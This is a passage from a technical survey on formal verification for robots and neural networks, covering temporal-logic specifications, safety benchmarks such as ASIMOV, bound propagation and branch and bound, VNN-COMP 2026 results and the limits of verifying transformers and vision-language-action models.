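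Drivers are harder to verify because their proofs need an accurate description of each device, and manufacturers' datasheets are often incomplete or wrong. Murphy, Rizaldi and colleagues instead derived a formal specification from the circuit design of a controller for I2C, a common connection between small computers and their sensors, and proved that the specification matches the design. This requires access to the design, which was open source in their case.

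### Deadlines, friction and contact

A motor command must be correct and arrive on time. VeriPhy detects missed deadlines but doesn't prove that the program will always meet them. Bohrer and colleagues made the program clear unused memory in every cycle to keep its running time predictable. It spends most of each cycle reading the distance sensor through unverified Python code. Erbsen's server theorem guarantees that the machine code "always eventually" satisfies its requirement, but sets no deadline. Engineers can find an upper limit on a program's running time by analysing the program together with the processor, and some proofs about real-time systems include this analysis.

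Delay also increases the distance a robot must keep to stay safe, which for the corridor robot is εV. If its controller ran only every 400 milliseconds, like the VLA in the LIBERO-RIG configuration, the distance would rise from 5.5 to 10 centimetres. If it had to wait seven seconds for a language model, the distance would be 1.75 metres.

Bohrer and colleagues justify assuming that their robot stops instantly by noting that it is slow relative to its braking power. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same brakes, a robot twice as fast would need about 10 centimetres to stop instead of 2.5, and one moving at walking pace would need about 90. A proof for a faster robot needs a braking rate, as in the stop-sign example, and that rate depends on friction between the wheels and the floor. The theorem takes the rate as given, so someone has to measure it on the most slippery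 floor in the house.

Contact is harder still, and neither proof deals with it. The corridor robot's whole task is to avoid touching anything, whereas a robot that fetches water has to grip a glass. If two fingers press on a glass of mass *m* from opposite sides, each with force *N*, friction can hold it only if

$$2\mu N \geq m(g + a)$$

where μ is the coefficient of friction, *g* is gravity and *a* is the upward acceleration of the hand. A full glass might weigh 400 grams. If the hand is still and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with about 4 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the figure is nearly 10. A thin glass that might break at 8 newtons would leave no grip that is provably safe both wet and dry.

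This formula covers only a steady grip. While the fingers close, each contact point can be apart, sticking or sliding, and each case has different equations of motion. Four contact points give 81 combinations. A proof about the grasp has to cover every combination that can occur and every switch between them.

### Proofs written with AI agents

The labour needed to write such proofs fell sharply in 2026, at least for software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help prove a theorem about xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for every line of the kernel, and took 102 days, including the development of the method.

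The theorem states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the only output they can see is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, and even if the power fails at any moment. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 during the proof, including some that would have crashed it.

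A fair comparison with the lightbulb project is difficult because Erbsen and colleagues also verified a compiler and a processor, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich took a model of the processor as given. Also, no second team proved the same theorem by hand. But a complete kernel proof in under four months is strong evidence that writing proofs now takes much less work, which is consistent with Dalrymple's reason for cancelling part of ARIA's programme.

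Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan for the agents in detail and were heavily involved in the specifications and intermediate layers. Their prompts were about three times as long as the paper's text. Rocq checks the proofs, so they didn't have to inspect those, but they had to make sure that the theorem meant what they intended. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the application-level theorem unfolds to 630 definitions over 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of the kernel.

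Like the robot in its charging dock, a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy the theorem, because the theorem doesn't require any output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. That check isn't enough for a robot, because a kernel that occasionally delayed a stop command by a second could cause a collision without violating the theorem.

The xv6 proof was possible because RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, had already adopted a detailed formal specification of what each instruction does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of memory, the disk controller and other devices, and found a bug in the official specification. The makers of a processor can decide what an instruction should do and then build the chip to match, but engineers have to measure how a wet glass slides, and the result may differ for the next glass.

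Rocq can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model, but it can't check whether the model matches the real kitchen. If the engineers enter a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the real value is 0.2, an AI agent could write a valid proof that a grip of 4 newtons holds the glass, and the glass would still slip. Proofs that take less work to produce could help engineers find out which measurements matter. An agent could attempt the same proof for wider and wider ranges of friction, and the range at which it first fails would suggest how accurately someone has to measure the glass's friction.

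## Stating what the agent must and must not do

The corridor robot's requirement, *d* ≥ 0, was unambiguous. A robot that fetches water has many requirements, and those closer to what people care about are harder to write down. The table sorts four of them by difficulty.

| Requirement | As a condition on measurable quantities | What people have to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the living room and kitchen. | The robot's position lies within an outline on the floor plan. | Whether an outstretched arm counts. |
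| Keep 0.5 m from people. | The shortest distance between the robot and any person is at least 0.5 m. | How the robot may hand over the glass. |
| Do not put a glass near a table edge. | When the gripper opens, the glass stands at least 10 cm from the nearest edge. | Why 10 cm, and for which tables. |
| Do not harm anyone. | No single condition covers it. | What counts as harm. |

The distance rule is easy to write, but it forbids the robot from putting the glass into anyone's hand. The robot could only leave the glass on a table and back away. Engineers would have to add an exception for the hand-over, perhaps with a speed limit. They would also have to decide what the robot should do when a person walks up to it. One option is to require only that the robot stand still while anyone is within 0.5 metres.

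The table-edge rule still refers to measurable quantities, but it stands in for the requirement that the glass should not fall. On a table with a raised rim, 2 centimetres might be enough. If a toddler can pull the tablecloth, even the middle of the table isn't safe. A proof would establish that the glass is at least 10 centimetres from the edge, but not that it won't fall.

This translation fails for harm. Engineers can measure the force of a collision, and *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside people. But a force limit doesn't cover a robot that leaves a spill on which someone slips an hour later, or one that gives a glass of water to a patient who must not drink before an operation. Whether the robot has harmed these people depends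 on later events, medical records and what would have happened without the robot, none of which the state *x* normally contains.

Grading harm by severity helps only partly. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes a scale in which grade S5 means severe injury, death or comparable irreversible harm. Grade S4 covers lesser injuries, an imminent risk of harm that requires intervention, and any breach of a predefined safety envelope. A program can detect a breach because engineers defined the envelope in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a risk was imminent.

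A specification therefore exists for the floor plan and, once people have agreed on exceptions and thresholds, for the two distances. For harm, engineers can only list conditions that prevent particular harms, and a proof covers only those conditions.

### Signal temporal logic and its margin

The temporal-logic formulas so far used statements that are either true or false at each moment. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds such statements by comparing a quantity with a threshold, such as *d* ≥ 0.5, where *d* now stands for the distance in metres to the nearest person. The operators can also have time limits. "Eventually" with the interval [0, 600] requires something to happen within 600 seconds, so a glass of water that arrives after that no longer satisfies the formula.

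STL also scores how well a trajectory satisfies a formula, using a number called robustness. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the rules for computing it. For a single comparison, robustness is the amount by which the quantity clears its threshold, here *d* − 0.5. For "always" it is the lowest value over time, and for "eventually" it is the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

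Suppose three successive images show the nearest person at 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 metres. The robustness of □(*d* ≥ 0.5) is then

$$\rho = \min(1.2-0.5,\ 0.8-0.5,\ 0.6-0.5) = \min(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) = 0.1$$

The robot kept the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. If the last distance had been 0.45 metres, the robustness would have been −0.05, and a negative value means a violation. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) interprets the size of the robustness value as the distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict, which makes the value easy to compare with measurement error. A camera that measures distance to within 10 centimetres, as in the earlier example, is only just accurate enough to confirm that the robot kept the rule.

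The score is also useful for training. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) uses it as a reward, so a trajectory that enters a forbidden region scores −0.05, while one that satisfies the formula scores 0.1. With this reward, a learning program can distinguish a narrow failure from a large one.

A violation can occur even when the score is positive, because the score covers only the moments at which someone measured. For example, if the images are 0.4 seconds apart, the robot is standing still and the person moves at up to 1.5 metres a second, the person could have come as close as 0.4 metres and stepped back between the images that show them 0.8 and 0.6 metres away.

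The score also depends on the choice of units. Suppose the formula also limits the tilt of the glass to 20 degrees, and the glass tilts by 12, which leaves a margin of 8. The score is the smaller of the distance and tilt margins. In metres, the distance margin is 0.1, so the score is 0.1. In centimetres, the distance margin is 10, so the score is 8, the tilt margin. The formula is satisfied either way, but the size of the score means little until engineers choose a common scale.

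A proof must show that the robustness is non-negative for every starting state in *I* and every history in *E*, not just on one trajectory. Tumova and colleagues note that algorithms can generally decide such questions for linear temporal logic, the version with true-or-false statements. For STL the problem is generally undecidable, which means that no algorithm settles every case, though engineers can still prove particular cases.

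### Formulas with the wrong meaning

Even specialists sometimes write a formula that differs from what they intend. In one example, Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must avoid a floor coated with epoxy. Their formula contains ¬□ *epoxy*, which only forbids the robot from staying on that floor forever. A robot that left it for a single moment would comply. The intended requirement, that the robot never be on that floor, is □¬ *epoxy*.

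In Manganaris and colleagues' example, the office robot must also never enter the conference room while it is occupied. They write this as □ *busy* ⇒ ¬ *inside*, where ⇒ means "implies". By the usual convention, □ applies only to *busy*, so the formula requires the robot to be outside only at the first moment, and only if the room stays occupied forever. Brackets around the whole implication would correct this: □(*busy* ⇒ ¬ *inside*).

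Both are surely notation errors, and the explanations beside the formulas make the intention clear. But a proof tool uses only the formula, so it would verify a robot that drives across the epoxy all day, as long as the robot leaves the floor once. Engineers can catch such errors by evaluating the formula on a few trajectories that people have already judged good or bad.

Some methods produce the formula without requiring anyone to write it by hand. Tumova and colleagues list programs that accept structured English or drawings on a screen, and others that learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. A learned formula can omit requirements that the examples didn't show. For instance, if no example includes carrying a glass past a sleeping dog, the formula may not specify how much room the agent must leave the dog.

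### Between harm and pixels

The AAAI agenda by Zheng and colleagues describes the specification gap between instructions like "do not harm humans", which are too vague for a formula, and pixels and neural activations, which are exact but have no meaning that a rule could use. A formula could require the 70,000th of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image to stay below 0.3, but that number can be the same for a white shirt and a white fridge.

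Zheng and colleagues propose working at an intermediate level, using symbolic descriptions such as scene graphs, which list the objects in view and the relations between them. For the errand, a scene graph might record that the glass is on the table, 8 centimetres from the edge, and that a person is standing in the doorway. Rules, planners and tests can all refer to these facts.

The weakness lies in how the robot obtains the description. Textbook temporal logic assumes a labelling function *L*, which gives the statements that are true in each state *x*. A robot has no access to *L*. It has a learned network *N*, which computes statements from an image. A proof about the symbolic description carries over directly to the real kitchen if

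$$N(h(x,v)) = L(x)$$

for every state *x* and every sensor noise *v* that the model allows, with *h* as the sensor function. If the network overlooks a person in dark clothes, the scene graph contains no person, and a planner that obeys every rule about people may drive into them. The equation is stricter than safety requires, because mistaking a coat stand for a person merely makes the robot stop. But even the weaker condition, that the network never miss a person, is a claim about a neural network and all the images it could receive.

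Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception is uncertain and want the description to include that uncertainty. The scene graph might then give a 90% probability that the shape in the doorway is a person. Probabilistic versions of temporal logic can handle such numbers, but the 90% would again come from a learned model, and someone would have to show that this probability is right.

Recent robot systems have the same weakness. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the software doesn't let the language-model agent declare a task finished until it has looked at the scene again. This guarantees that the agent looks, but not that it correctly judges what it sees. The labels for objects can also change from one look to the next, so a rule about "the red cup" may no longer match any object. The software does guarantee a correct answer about whether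 the gripper has grasped something.

Google DeepMind's robot models can detect when a person enters their working area, and they are designed to stop in response. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Judging when something has happened is also difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's planning model for robots finds the moment of a key event in a video with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. The model assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time. For the errand, *delivered* has to become true at the right moment, because a robot that lets go of the glass a second too early drops it.

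### How well models recognise danger

When no formula describes a dangerous situation, researchers can at least measure whether models recognise it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are "hard to exhaustively enumerate", such as not placing a soft toy on a hot stove.

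Part of the ASIMOV benchmark is built from real images of homes and offices. A model proposes a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes instructions for the robot, some of them undesirable in that scene. Other questions come from hospital injury reports. The validation set has 2,273 instructions with 1,140 human labels, and the score is the share of cases in which a tested model's judgment of what is undesirable matches people's.

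The best result, 84.3%, required a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English placed before the model's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws "are in English". A language model can now apply an English rule, but what the rule means in each case depends on the model, so the rule still has no fixed meaning that a proof could use.

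Jindal and colleagues followed in September 2025 with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos and 164 pairs of an image and a constraint. In the written scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. The top score was only 66% when they had to judge how severe an injury would be after a given action. Accuracy on videos was 27 percentage points lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5.

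The images test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. For example, the model may be told that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that heavier objects need both arms, and that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms. It then has to point to the objects it may lift, and pointing to a forbidden one counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. These rules are precise enough to write as formulas, so the failures are mostly in judging from a picture whether an object meets them. This is direct evidence that an agent with symbolic rules still needs reliable perception to follow them.

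Those models are more than a year old, and the scores can improve quickly. Jindal and colleagues needed only 200 training examples to bring a specialised model's violation rate below that of every major model they tested. Hansen and Xu claim significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, though this is Google's own evaluation.

Even a robot with a very high score would make many errors in daily use. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of imagined care-home robots that fetch residents water for their pills. In that example, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day.

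The scores also cover few of the cases that are hardest to specify, where people disagree about whether an action is dangerous and engineers can't write a specification that satisfies all of them. Jindal and colleagues made the scoring more reliable by removing written scenes on which their five raters disagreed too much, and by keeping an image only if at least 80% of raters agreed that it contained a forbidden object.

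The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers decisions during a task. It measures whether a model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own governance scheme for robots, calls the test necessary but insufficient because it doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory may want robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work close to patients.

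### Requirements nobody wrote down

The errand's formula forbids hitting anyone and requires that the glass arrive upright. A robot could satisfy it and still bring a glass of vinegar, leave the tap running and drive over the cat's tail.

One way to define "unsafe" exactly is to declare the list of facts and rules complete. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of how robots should respond to unclear or unsafe instructions, does this for a production cell and a mobile robot. Each has ten numbered safety rules, and an instruction is unsafe if its literal meaning breaks at least one. *CATWAY* also declares the scene description complete and instructs the model not to infer further objects or capabilities. This works in a benchmark, but a description of a family kitchen cannot truthfully be declared complete.

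Accident records can supply some of the missing rules. The hospital reports behind ASIMOV cover about 500,000 injuries a year. In one case, a mother gave her ten-year-old daughter a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead of the liquid she meant to give her. A robot could make the same mistake with the vinegar. But the records cover injuries in homes that mostly have no robots with arms, so they miss many of the accidents such robots would introduce.

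Sermanet and colleagues also automated the search for gaps. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot that follows it strictly may refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Amendments of this kind raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

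These amendments make it harder to prove that an agent follows the rules. "Do not injure" refers to an event that engineers could try to define, whereas "minimise harm" requires comparing all the consequences of every available action. Sermanet and colleagues report that after ten rounds the rules tend to be general and verbose. Like falsification, the search can also miss gaps, so some may remain when the model finds no more.

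A specification can instead list what the robot may change. For the errand, this might be the glass, the water in it, the doors on the way and the robot's own position, while everything else has to stay as it was. If the engineers forget a permission, such as pushing a chair aside, the robot may fail to bring the water, but that usually does less harm than a forgotten prohibition. The rule protects only what the state *x* contains, so a robot that provably follows it can still run over a cat that the model leaves out.

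## Proving properties of a neural network

Once a requirement is precise, engineers still have to show that the robot's neural network meets it. For a single network, they ask whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. With *P* for the condition on the input and *Q* for the requirement on the output, a verification tool tries to decide whether

$$\exists x:\ P(x) \wedge \neg Q(N(x))$$

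∃ means "there exists", and *N*(*x*) is the network's output for the input *x*. For example, *P* might allow every distance reading below half a metre, and *Q* might require the commanded speed to be zero. If the tool finds an input that breaks the requirement, anyone can confirm this by running the network once. If it proves that no such input exists, the network meets the requirement for every input that *P* allows.

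### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of the networks that researchers verify use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and *y* must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method computes a range for each unit and adds the ranges. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method finds that *y* lies between 0 and 2, and the check is inconclusive. The true range of *y* is 0 to 1, because one of the units is always zero. The method overestimates the range because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same *x*, so it adds the first unit's value at *x* = 1 to the second unit's value at *x* = −1.

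Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second unit is zero, so *y* is between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for *x* between −1 and 0. Both halves meet the requirement, so the whole range does too.

Linear bounds give the same answer without a split. For each unit, the tool stores one straight line that lies above the unit's output and another that lies below it. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (−*x* + 1)/2. When the tool adds these two upper bounds, *x* cancels, leaving *y* ≤ 1. In a larger network, the tool carries such lines through the network layer by layer, a method called bound propagation.

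Sometimes lines aren't enough. The function

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

is zero for negative *x*, rises to a peak of 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and falls back to zero at *x* = 1. Suppose *y* must stay below 0.6. For the second unit, any line α(2*x* − 1) with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so *y* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 − α(2*x* − 1). The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives *y* ≤ 0.75 and leaves the check inconclusive. After a split at *x* = 0, both units are zero on the left. On the right, the first unit is simply *x*, and α = 0.5 gives *y* ≤ 0.5. The network therefore meets the requirement. This method is called branch and bound: the tool computes bounds, splits any part that is still undecided, and computes tighter bounds for the pieces.

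The number of pieces can grow exponentially, because each unit whose input can be either positive or negative may need a split, and *n* such units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. However, a tool can stop splitting a piece once that piece's bounds satisfy the requirement. Tools can also split the input range instead of the units, which works well for five inputs. But halving the range of each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image would give 2 to the power of 150,528 pieces.

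The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses a theoretical way to avoid loose bounds. For any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and for which plain intervals give tight enough bounds. However, the known construction probably makes the second network exponentially large.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as many other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

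Turning such a puzzle into a network shows why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks built this way. Each puzzle has a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding the outputs of one such unit per condition gives the number of failed conditions.

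The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. The peak function above can do this because, between 0 and 1, it is zero only at the two ends. An input solves the puzzle if all the peaks and failure counts are zero. A tool that could quickly answer every query about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

The theorem means that, unless P = NP, every method that always gives a correct answer will take impractically long on some networks. A particular robot's network may not be among them. The question is generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, but branch and bound can settle any query about a ReLU network, given exact arithmetic and enough time. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that may answer "unknown", such as bound propagation without splitting, which is fast.

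Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but more of its units need splitting. Researchers have to test trained networks to find out how hard they are to verify in practice.

### What the best tools can verify

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural-network verification tools. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its regular track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics chip. The α in its name refers to adjustable slopes like the one in the peak example.

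That share depends a good deal on which queries the organisers include. Almost a third of them concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and without these the share is 91%. The competition also changes each year: the regular track had 16 sets of queries in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 24 in 2026. The results for individual sets are therefore more informative than the overall shares, which aren't a good measure of progress.

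| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
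| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, so the worst case is the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations mentioned above. When researchers first tried to verify them, some queries took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query.

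The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all the queries about VGG16 but only 61.5% of those about the vision transformers, even though VGG16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger transformer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the VGG16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, and the team that proposed the transformer queries had removed the easy ones. Still, the table gives little reason to expect a tool that can handle a convolutional network of a given size to handle a transformer of that size.

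Training also affects whether a network's properties can be proved. Some image classifiers in the competition had been trained specifically to make proofs about them possible. Their designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these networks, allowing over 16 minutes for each, and about 5% still timed out.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries without an incorrect answer. Two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. AI agents can therefore speed up work on verification tools as well as on proofs about software. However, the competition results don't prove that Vibecheck is free of bugs.

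### What a vision-language-action model adds

VLAs and language models are mostly transformers, whose central operation is attention. The network computes several lists of numbers for every image patch and word. It multiplies lists from different patches and words to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average another set of lists. Attention therefore multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, while an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed parameters.

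Interval bounds can be loose when a network multiplies two related values, because they ignore the relation. Suppose *q* lies between 1 and 3 and *k* between 2 and 4. Interval bounds put their product between 2 and 12, but if *k* always equals 5 − *q*, the true range is only 4 to 6.25. Splitting the range of inputs into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. A finite number of splits can make straight-line bounds exact for ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces, but not for a product, which is curved.

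Bounding each weight separately causes a similar problem, because it ignores that the weights must add up to one. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. From the ranges alone, the second weight could be as large as the first, with both at 0.5. But the lowest values in the three ranges already add up to one, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

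Language models also generate text one word at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the software draws a word at random using those probabilities and feeds it back into the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible plans of 20 words. Every word has a probability above zero, so a claim like "the planner never writes 'open the oven'" is false unless the software excludes unlikely words before each draw. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to a bounded version of this process, using a temporal logic for probabilities.

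A VLA's action expert often runs the same network several times to refine random noise into commands. A verifier computes the bounds for each run from those of the previous run, so errors can accumulate. If every run made the bounds 30% too wide, after ten runs they would be almost 14 times as wide as they should be.

The noise is hard to cover in a proof because it usually comes from a normal distribution, which has no largest value. A chunk of 50 actions for seven joints would need 350 random numbers. If a proof covered only numbers within four standard deviations of the mean, about 2% of chunks would contain at least one number outside that range. Engineers could fix this by restricting the noise to that range in the robot's software.

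Size is also a problem, since π0.5 is 24 times the size of VGG16. Linear bounds can take more memory than the network itself, because a tool may have to store a coefficient for each unit-input pair. For 4,096 units and 150,528 inputs, that is about 617 million coefficients, or 2.5 gigabytes, for one set of lines in a single layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard tools must fit the parameters and coefficients on one chip. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several chips. The added memory lets a tool process a larger network but doesn't tighten the bounds.

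### Proofs about transformers

The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP are much simpler than those in a robot. They have two or three layers and classify 32-by-32-pixel images with about 60% accuracy. They also use a simpler method than usual to rescale numbers between layers, chosen to make verification easier. The queries allow each colour value to change by at most one step out of 255.

One tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 of these queries. However, the designers had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly claimed to have proved everything would probably get a perfect score here. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other networks.

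Several 2026 papers improve the bounds for attention. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses adjustable lines instead of fixed ones. Its method verified many cases that earlier methods couldn't, and its advantage in tightness grew with the depth of the network, which is encouraging for VLAs because they are deep. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises exactly over the step that turns attention scores into weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also improves the bounds.

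Zhang and colleagues applied their method to larger models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. These language models from 2019 have 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the larger is more than half the size of the compact VLA-Adapter. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per case. A search for counterexamples suggests that the property may hold in up to 90.9% of cases, so the bounds were too loose to settle many of the cases the method didn't certify.

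These certificates cover very small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the words. According to Zhang and colleagues, the changes are typically 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. A certificate for "bring the water" therefore wouldn't cover "fetch the water".

It is also doubtful whether the results for whole models are proofs in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues call them sound, but their bounds through several layers include an error term that they estimate from samples. For GPT-2, they double this estimate. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. Doubling the largest sampled error is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that every error is below the doubled value. They also give a formula for a guaranteed but looser bound.

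*BlockCert* (2025) scales to TinyLlama, a small chatbot with 1.1 billion parameters. It splits the model into blocks, replaces each with an extracted version and combines the blocks' errors using a theorem checked in the proof assistant Lean. But it measures those errors on a set of test prompts and explicitly claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

Which model is the largest anyone has verified therefore depends on what counts as verification. Among the results above, VGG16, which isn't a transformer, is the largest with bounds that don't rely on samples. This may change quickly. Ladner and colleagues list a September 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, by the developers of another competition tool, who aim to verify large GPT models.

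None of these proofs covers a full VLA. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes such models as "far beyond the reach" of existing tools and verifies only a small module that makes the final choice of action.

### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Most of these methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. If a computer starts with 100,000,000, adds 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. If a robot brakes only when this output is positive, whether it brakes depends on the order of the operations. Graphics chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

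In earlier years, the competition organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked the inputs exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results in other environments.

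Rounding matters both in the tool's calculations and in the robot's. PyRAT, which came third, keeps its results sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. To allow for rounding on the robot, engineers can prove a slightly stricter requirement, such as a speed limit of 0.49 metres a second instead of 0.5. The margin has to be larger than the worst rounding error in the network, so they also have to bound that error. VLAs make this harder because they often run in 16-bit formats, and one common format can't store 257 exactly.

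Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Some of these answers were invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. To guard against false proofs, Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers would then have to trust the checker instead of a large, fast-changing tool.

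### Why robustness around one image is not safety

Many competition queries are about local robustness. The tool starts with one image *x*₀ and checks that the network gives the same label to every image close to it:

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0)$$

The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest change in any single colour value. If ε is 1/255, the set contains copies of the original image with a little noise. It usually doesn't contain the next image from a moving camera, because shifting a picture by one pixel changes the values along every sharp edge by much more than that.

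One set of queries, MetaRoom, does include camera movement in indoor scenes, but the movements are as small as ten micrometres or 0.00025 degrees. The tool α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 queries. A robot driving at half a metre a second moves about 1.7 centimetres between images, which is roughly 1,700 times as far as ten micrometres.

A robust label may still be wrong. If the network mistakes a person in dark clothes for a coat stand, it may do so for every image in the set, and the proof would still be valid because it only shows that the label stays the same across the set.

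A robot can correctly label a person in every image and still hit them because it brakes too late. A safety proof therefore has to cover the robot's movement and every state it can get into, not just images close to a few test images.

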